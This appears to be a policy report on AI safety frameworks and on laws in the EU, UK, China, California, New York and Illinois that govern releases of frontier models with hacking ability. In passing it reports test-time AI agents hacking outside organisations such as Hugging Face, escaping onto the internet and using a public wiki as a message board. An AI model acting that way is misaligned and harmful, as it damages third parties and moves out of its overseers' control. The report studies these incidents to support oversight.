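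The frameworks that do exist are often too vague to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores were low, which the researchers thought might be natural for such a young field. More seriously for release decisions, they found that the wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments. A commitment that vague can hardly meet the condition that its text required the company's action.

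Companies could pay outsiders to check whether they follow their safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends such reviews because compliance is often unclear. At the time, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had committed to them. A review could establish whether a company followed its rules, but the reviewer would still have to ask whether the rules changed any release decisions.

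The promise not to deploy has never had a clear public test. No signatory appears to have said that it abandoned a model because it could not keep the risk below its threshold. Companies choose their own thresholds, so they can also avoid having to withhold a model by raising them. The promise makes no exception for rivals' behaviour, so it is hard to reconcile with the newer frameworks that let a company do less to reduce risk when its competitors do less.

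### Independent ratings

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI. For the summer 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Five of the companies also answered a survey. The experts chose their own weights, and FLI averaged their grades on a US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0.

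| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, which Cumming (2025) announced in December in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*. Meta rose from D to D+, while xAI fell from D to F. Small grade changes deserve little attention because they can come from a reviewer's changed opinion or from the two indicators FLI added.

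The overall grades are also a poor guide to release decisions. Only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, and others cover topics such as privacy, watermarks and military contracts. The index covers more than disclosure, including what tests a company ran and how it handled incidents. But it depends heavily on public documents and the companies' own answers, and no indicator measures whether a commitment changed a particular release. The evidence also ends before Fable 5, the Hugging Face attack and Astra.

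The reviewers' written findings are more useful than their grades. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger limit. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a replacement. A company that rewrites a pledge before it becomes inconvenient never has to formally break it, and the pledge can't change its release decisions.

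The index found a different weakness at xAI. The company has thresholds, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision. If none exists, xAI could release any model, even one that crosses a threshold, without violating its framework.

### Missed deadlines and late documents

xAI had already missed a deadline of its own. It published a draft framework in time for the Paris summit in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. May passed without one. xAI published the finished framework in August, and does not appear to have explained the delay. In July, in between, it released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, and it published that model's safety documentation only in August. The missing framework evidently did not hold up the release.

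In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and limits, although it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on major models. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller technical report in June. In that report, Google disclosed that the model had reached its early-warning level for help with hacking, though not the threshold itself. By then people had been using the model for almost three months. Google first said that the March release was experimental and that full documentation would follow. In August, when 60 British politicians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments, Google replied that it was meeting the commitments and that the model had gone through safety checks, including checks by outside testers.

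Calling a model experimental doesn't make it less useful to an attacker, though Google's defence has some merit, since companies often release unfinished versions to learn from users. Google later did better, publishing safety documentation for Gemini 3 Pro around its launch in November 2025, so public criticism may have had some effect.

Anthropic has faced a similar complaint about Mythos Preview. A forum post, *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, alleges that the company missed its own policy's deadline for explaining how the model changed its risk assessment. Anthropic did publish that discussion in the system card of 7 April, so the dispute seems to be about when the duty began. The company does not appear to have replied to the post. Even if the allegation is correct, missing the deadline was a much smaller failure than publishing nothing, but it involves the company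 that the index ranks first.

In September, OpenAI may have missed its 30-minute limit for dealing with very serious alerts, about a month after announcing it. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system took 15 minutes to flag the agent that had got onto the internet on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI may not have classed the alert as very serious, in which case the limit did not apply.

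### Do frameworks work by preparing companies?

A framework could have most of its effect long before a release, by making a company build tests, hire staff and develop safeguards. The company would then be ready to restrict a dangerous model sensibly when one arrived, and outsiders would see no dramatic decision. Evidence from release decisions may therefore miss much of the framework's effect.

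OpenAI's record gives this idea some support. OpenAI says it has strengthened its hacking safeguards with every launch since February, when it first treated a model as High. For GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that read the model's internal activity, and for Astra it trained the model itself to refuse more reliably. Its programme for vetting defenders was seven months old when Astra came out, so OpenAI could already give some users more access than others. It also added an alignment evaluation that can block its own staff from using a new model.

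The tests seem to have been useful again in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models met the Critical threshold and resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests. OpenAI responded by making them refuse more high-risk requests, even though this made them less useful than GPT-6 Astra for security work that OpenAI permits. The change mattered because GPT-6.2 Astra was considerably better at hacking. In a test on recent flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, it ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 50.5% for the cheaper Sol.

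A stronger example concerns biology. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons. Its policy already required stronger protections in that case, and Anthropic cited the policy when it released the model with suitable classifiers, which it had been developing for months. The policy changed the conditions of the release but may not have changed its date.

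OpenAI also failed to prepare where preparation was most needed. It defined the Critical level in April 2025 without specifying the safeguards for it, and was still writing them when Astra's test results came in 16 months later. The purpose of a framework is to make companies think about protections early, even though these are hard to design for a model that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI also started monitoring all its tool-using tests only in response to the Hugging Face attack, although its framework already required protection against a model's own misbehaviour.

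It is also unclear whether the framework caused the preparation that did take place. The account comes from OpenAI, which needed similar safeguards anyway to sell security tools to defenders. Anthropic built broadly similar vetted access, hacking classifiers and monitoring, although its policy had no hacking threshold. Its work on safeguards against biological weapons probably helped, because a company that has built one good classifier can build another more easily. Anthropic's hacking safeguards may therefore partly result from an older commitment.

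Comparing companies would not settle the question either. The companies with the most detailed frameworks also tend to do the most testing, but cautious managers would probably do both even if the frameworks had no effect on testing. Watching one company before and after it adopts a new threshold would be more informative. Anthropic could provide that evidence by adding a threshold for hacking, particularly if it first published which safeguards it already planned to build.

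## What do binding rules in the European Union require, and can they stop a release?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties with fines and to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release. By early December the Commission had asked companies many questions but apparently had not changed any release.

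### Which models the law covers

The Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm across the EU. A model has systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate a model itself, as the law firm Steptoe explains. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that a model will reach it, but can argue that its model is an exception.

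A small model trained only to write exploits could fall below the threshold, and the Commission would then have to notice and designate it. The strongest hacking models of 2026 are almost certainly above the threshold, although their developers rarely publish the figures.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says these duties also apply to open-source models with systemic risk, so a developer can't avoid them by publishing the weights. However, the Act only covers models that a company places on the EU market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Supplying a model free of charge counts as placing it on the market if the company does so in the course of business.

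### The four duties in Article 55

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises what Article 55 demands of these developers. They must:

- evaluate the model to find and reduce systemic risks, which includes adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to misuse the model or break its safeguards
- assess and mitigate the systemic risks it could create
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
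- protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and attack

The article sets no limit on how well a model may hack. The Act's preamble mentions offensive cyber capabilities as a possible systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists "cyber offence" among the dangers developers must address. This isn't much more specific than NIST's advice for a developer deciding what to do with an exploit-writing model. Most of the detail is in a separate document.

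### How the Code of Practice handles a release

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that sign can use the code to show they are meeting their legal duties.

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to assess four risks for every covered model, including cyber offence. Cyber offence includes giving beginners significant help with large-scale attacks, and automating the discovery of flaws or the writing of exploits. Anthropic's own policy has no hacking threshold, but Anthropic signed the Code, so it has to analyse hacking for the models it sells in Europe and decide what level of risk it would refuse to accept.

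To make that decision, a signatory first writes a framework that divides each risk into tiers, which it must define by measurable model capabilities where it can. It then tests the model, estimates how much its safeguards help, and leaves a margin for error. It may continue development or release the model only if it finds the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market.

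The Code lets developers define the tiers. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, wrote a template in which the unacceptable tier for hacking is a model that lacks adequate safeguards and can carry out sophisticated attacks by itself, but developers don't have to use that wording. A company could therefore set its limit well above what its models can do. That would be harder than under a purely voluntary framework, because the company must justify its tiers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Signatories also recognise that they will often need methods that are "at least the state of the art".

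#### The model report

According to the law firm BCLP, a signatory must prepare a report for the AI Office on a model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market. The report must explain why the company decided to proceed and what would make that reasoning fail. This is far more than CAISI's voluntary agreements are known to require.

The AI Office may have no time to object before a release, because the report is due only by release day. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends a shorter one first. If it released a model on 1 March 2027, the AI Office might not see the full report until 22 March, when attackers could already have been using the model for three weeks.

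#### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Signatories must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched early for a suitable evaluator and found none. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, has called outside testing an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 itself only requires evaluation and adversarial testing, so a company that hasn't signed the Code could argue that its own staff can do both.

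The Act requires companies to report incidents "without undue delay", which the Code replaces with deadlines. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. If the five-day rule applied, a first report was due by 25 July, although the Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI for missing that date.

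### Who signed the Code, and what the others must show

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral are on the Commission's list of signatories, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Amazon also signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers of open-weight models do not appear to have signed.

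A company that refuses to sign the Code still has all the duties in Article 55. It has to show what the Commission calls "alternative adequate means" of meeting them. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code and explain the differences, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta can therefore do its evaluations differently, but it can't leave them out for a model it offers in Europe.

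The Commission can fine a signatory for infringing the Act, but not merely for breaking the Code. A late model report would probably be useful evidence that the company had neglected its legal duties, but the Commission would still have to establish that it had.

### What the Commission can do to a model

The Commission's powers come from four articles of the Act, and the first three increase in severity:

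| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | To check whether a developer complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so | The information is insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigating |
| 93 | Request safeguards, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
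| 101 | Fine the developer | The developer broke the rules intentionally or through negligence |

For evaluations, the procedural rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, refer to access through the developer's programming interface or by further technical means, including source code. A draft of such rules would also have let inspectors see model weights and the computers that host them, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*.

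A developer that fails to comply with a measure the European Commission "requests" under Article 93 can be fined. The article's wording, reproduced in the Commission's *Article 93*, leaves some doubt about how the Commission would use it against a hacking model. The clause on enforcing compliance mentions Articles 53 and 54, which mostly concern documentation, copyright and legal representatives, but not Article 55. The Commission can demand new safeguards only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on restricting and withdrawing models states no such condition. The Commission might argue that it could withdraw a model without evaluating it, though the developer would surely contest this in court.

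Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case. Anthropic made promises to the US government in June before it got Fable 5 back. In a European settlement of the same dispute, the Commission could have made promises about safeguards legally enforceable.

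Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in sales could pay up to €600 million. A developer with €50 million in sales could pay up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. The calculation uses turnover from the previous financial year, which is lower than a fast-growing company's current turnover. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or denying access to a model.

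#### Why this is not preclearance

A developer that has notified the Commission and done its own assessment can put a model on sale without waiting for a response. Nothing in Articles 91 to 93 makes a release depend on a test by the AI Office or on its reply to a model report. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), a press summary of the new powers, describes the Commission as able to evaluate models "before release", which could give the wrong impression that developers must wait for an inspection.

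The EU is at the sixth level on the scale from internal policy to preclearance, where an authority can stop a release only if it intervenes, and it might not act in time. An order to withdraw a model would do little about published weights or exploits that customers had already written. It would also apply only to the EU market, so a criminal elsewhere could keep using the model against European targets.

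### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set of questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another covered copyright and training data, and Mondaq reports that it went to more than 30 companies. Arab 48 reports that the recipients of the August requests included Chinese firms.

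The requests became more pointed after the incidents with AI agents. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents.

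In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Citing that report, Constantin (2026) wrote in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The Commission also called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts whose alerts can trigger an evaluation.

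On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions. Virkkunen said the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since. She added that investigations were possible but information requests always come first, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). No later step seems to be public.

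Virkkunen's remarks show how much the system depends on what developers report. She confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but said the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also thought the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A duty to report can't help much with incidents that developers don't notice.

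It is also unclear whether OpenAI met its duty to report promptly. On 5 September the company confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but Regnier would not say when the report arrived. Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks. If they told the Commission only in September, it would be hard to argue that they reported "without undue delay".

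About ten weeks passed between the first requests and the November questions, while the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models about a day after a warning. The Commission's slower procedure gives a developer a chance to answer and limits the risk of mistakes such as withdrawing a model over a minor jailbreak. But it has no obvious fast route for a model that is already helping attackers. The AI Office is also fairly small. Agence Europe reported that, before August, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety.

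### Does the Act apply to a test that goes wrong?

The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers think the Act does not apply to them. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but will if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official thought this had happened with Hugging Face.

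The Commission's position makes practical sense, because otherwise a developer whose model was unreleased could cause a great deal of damage in Europe without answering to the AI Office. But the legal text supports it less clearly. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but legislators presumably meant deliberate trials, not escapes. The Commission may have a stronger argument if the model was already on sale in Europe when the test took place, because the developer can't easily claim that the test was work done before the model reached the market.

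No court has decided the point. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted in October that the Commission had found no infringement and imposed no penalty. If the lawyers are right, the EU's rules would apply to a dangerous model only when the company began to sell it, so they would not cover much of the risk that OpenAI's pauses were meant to address.

### Models that Europe did not get

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, the duties in Article 55 had applied for eight months, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model, and Virkkunen pointed out to a member of the European Parliament that giving access where necessary would become mandatory only in August.

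The AI Act can't make a company offer a model in Europe. If a developer gives no one in the EU access to a model, it has not placed the model on the EU market, and the AI Office has no clear right to inspect it. Criminals who obtained the model could still use it to attack European hospitals and power companies, which would not have it for their own defence.

The Act doesn't exempt models released to only a few customers, so if Anthropic supplied Mythos Preview to even one European company on commercial terms, it probably placed the model on the market. This became more likely in June, when Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to more than 15 countries. It isn't clear whether the AI Office ever treated Mythos Preview as covered by the Act, or whether Anthropic sent the office a model report.

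Cornelißen reports that by 10 September ENISA was testing two of the newest models, Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether either company gave ENISA access because the law had changed. The Commission's best leverage is that developers want European customers, and it would lose that leverage over a company willing to stay out of the European market.

### Britain and China

The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but its government does not appear to have put a bill before Parliament. UK AISI tests models by agreement, and no British authority has a specific power to delay a release because a model can hack.

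General criminal law still applies. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to break into computers, or to supply a program while believing that someone is likely to use it for a break-in. In theory, the second offence could cover a developer that released a hacking model with no safeguards. It would be difficult to prosecute a company whose model has many lawful uses and which tried to block the harmful ones. The law also applies only after an offence, so it provides no way to examine a model before criminals have it.

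China's rules come closer to requiring approval before release. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, regulators test the service, and the company can't launch it until they accept the registration.

Those tests are mainly about what a chatbot tells people. The technical requirements that China's standards committee issued in February 2024 list 31 risks, including content that threatens state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial secrets. A model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. Developers were also supposed to pay attention to the risk that someone would use a model to write malicious software, but the document set no threshold for that and included no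 test of whether a model can attack a network. A national standard with a similar focus on content has since replaced it.

Since 2021, another Chinese rule has required makers of network products to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. It also bars others from publishing details before a fix is available, except in limited circumstances. The rule restricts what people in China can do with a zero-day that a model finds, but not who may use the model.

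The registration system also covers services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or publishing weights abroad. Moonshot AI could therefore comply with it and still let anyone in the world download Kimi K3.

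## What do the laws of California, New York and Illinois require?

Congress has passed no law on frontier models, so the main binding American rules come from California, New York and Illinois. Their laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. No authority in these states can block a release because a model is too good at hacking. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk but later repealed it. Only California's law is in force, and the state does not appear to have brought a case under it by early December 2026.

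### One template in three states

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes both laws and New York's RAISE Act as sharing one template.

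The table draws on AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act (2026), and the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Illinois Senate passed.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
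| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with full duties | More than $500 million in revenue the year before | Same | Same |
| Due by release | A report that summarises risk assessments and their results | Same | Same, in machine-readable form |
| Hacking that counts as a catastrophic risk | An attack by a model without meaningful human oversight that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
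| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who can seek it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

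The computation threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, cited outside estimates that only a few models exceeded the threshold, but expected other major developers to cross it soon. DeepSeek's latest models were below it, even though CAISI had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than similar American models.

Unlike the European Commission, state officials cannot designate a smaller model as covered, even if they consider it dangerous. A small exploit-writing model could therefore fall outside all three laws, especially since they cover only general-purpose models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

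Developers with less revenue don't need a framework. They still have to publish a short report on each new frontier model, report incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risks. But the main penalty clauses in all three laws mention only large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could train a model above the threshold, publish nothing about it and face no penalty under those clauses.

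### When hacking counts as a catastrophic risk

A framework only has to address "catastrophic risk". The definition includes a model giving someone expert-level help with chemical or biological weapons, but it includes hacking only if the model carries out the attack "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

This leaves out much of what people fear from hacking models. If a criminal used a model to write an exploit and then directed an attack on a power company himself, it would probably not meet the definition, however much damage it did. Lawyers could also argue about how much direction counts as meaningful, for example when an attacker gives an agent one instruction and leaves it to work for hours.

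The damage must also come from a single incident. Suppose criminals use a model in 500 automated attacks that each cause $5 million in damage. The total is $2.5 billion, but no single attack comes close to $1 billion. Most ransomware probably falls outside the laws for this reason.

Still, these thresholds are much lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A company can't necessarily use its voluntary policy to comply, which may be one reason OpenAI has a separate Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic also published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025. That framework covers hacking, unlike the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

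### What a developer must publish at release

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must state the model's intended uses, any restrictions on them, and basic facts such as its release date and languages. Large developers must also summarise how they assessed catastrophic risks, what they found and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card with this information is enough, so OpenAI and Anthropic probably had little to change.

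Giving a model to selected customers or publishing its weights counts as a release. A developer that limits a model to trusted partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, therefore still has to produce the report. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as a release.

The duty would have mattered for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, whose developers published safety documentation late. If a developer did the same today with a model above the computation threshold, California could seek a penalty for the delay, because SB 53 has no exception for releases that a company calls experimental. But a company can publish the report at the same time as the model, leaving outsiders no time to object before the release.

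### How a company's own plan becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large developer to write a framework describing its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased weights and risks from its internal use of its models. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer fails to publish or follow the framework, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following it.

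A developer's framework might promise that a red team will spend four weeks trying to break the safeguards of any model able to take over a company network before the model is released to the public. If the developer releases such a model after two weeks of testing, it breaks the law even if nobody is harmed. Without the law, it would only have broken a promise. If it then claims that the red team had all four weeks, it commits a second violation.

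The developer could have avoided this by promising less. If the framework called for "appropriate testing", the attorney general would have to show that two weeks was not appropriate. A California State Assembly committee acknowledged in its analysis that SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. New York's wording is slightly stricter because a framework there must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

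A developer can also change its framework, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons. If it cut the red team's time to two weeks on 1 March and released the model on 2 March, the public might not learn of the change until 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the published version still applied on 2 March, but the law is unclear on this.

All three laws are therefore at the fifth of the seven levels of bindingness, where a developer must follow a plan that it writes itself. The new penalties make precise promises legally riskier than vague ones, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Stelling and colleagues had already found that these frameworks were often too vague to check.

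Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* observes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do, which holds them all to the same rules. That is useful because a company that publishes its tests no longer competes with rivals that are free to publish nothing. Brookings also describes the catastrophic-risk standard as a "duty of care" that courts can evaluate, which seems to overstate the law. A court can decide whether a company followed its own framework, but SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to do what a reasonable company would have done.

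The penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that counts as large, whereas a fine under the EU's AI Act can reach 3% of turnover. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, so repeated breaches might cost much more. A public lawsuit would probably do a large developer more damage than the penalty.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over this mechanism began in February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for hacking, and the Midas Project said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. It said OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place.

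OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that have High hacking ability and can also work autonomously for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had shown such autonomy.

The Midas Project's reading seems better, because the framework attaches these safeguards to the High level for hacking and does not mention autonomy there. OpenAI had explained its reading in the system card, so it would be hard to show that the company misled anyone. But SB 53's exception for reasonable, good-faith mistakes covers only what a company says, not a failure to follow its framework. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release.

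The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no case against OpenAI seems to have become public. A ruling would have mattered more than the $1 million at stake, because it would have shown whether a developer may choose the most convenient reading of its own ambiguous promise. California does not appear to have enforced SB 53 in any other case either.

A company that publishes a separate framework to satisfy the law could make only modest promises in it and keep the ambitious ones in its voluntary policy. If the company then broke the voluntary policy, the attorney general might have to prove that the policy was a misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, which is probably harder than proving that the company broke its framework.

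### New York's lost ban on unreasonable risk

New York nearly adopted a much stronger rule. In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the state legislature had passed a version of the RAISE Act that would bar large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that version, a court could have judged the release itself by a standard the developer had not written.

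Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment that made those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed and replaced the entire original article, dropping its ban on unreasonable risk. The original was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, so the ban may have been in force for about a week in March, though nobody appears to have tried to use it.

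New York also dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The maximum fine for a first violation had been $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amended law as closer to California's.

The word "unreasonable" was a serious weakness in the ban, because a developer could not have predicted how a court would apply it to a model like GPT-6 Astra. But judges apply similar standards to other dangerous products, and the ban would have covered even a developer that fully followed its own undemanding framework.

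Under the final act, from 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of running the system. The statement must include the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. This requirement is a little like a licence, but the section does not provide for refusing a statement because a model is dangerous. A developer that does not file can be fined $1,000 a day, on top of what it owes. Illinois has a similar requirement from the same date.

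New York created a new office within its Department of Financial Services, which can write rules to implement the act. The office may consider requiring more reports, for example after a serious incident, so New York could tighten its disclosure rules without returning to the legislature. SB 53 gives no comparable general power to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under that law.

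### How a state would learn of a violation

Most evidence that a company broke its framework would be inside the company. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quoted Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough".

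SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them every month on any investigation. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These rules do not cover an engineer in another team who notices a problem, though California's general whistleblower law may. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that Connecticut has a narrower law centred on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

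#### Audits in Illinois

Illinois went further by requiring an annual audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as having no equivalent in California or New York. The Senate-passed text sets these conditions:

- The auditor must have access to expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings.
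- The auditor sees all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor reads them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.
- The report covers whether the developer substantially complied, where it departed from the rules and how good its internal controls are.
- The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

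An audit like this could have helped with the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, because an outsider with access to OpenAI's records could have checked which safeguards were in place. But the auditor assesses compliance, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. The audits are also annual, and companies can release models without waiting for one. The first reports may not appear until late 2028.

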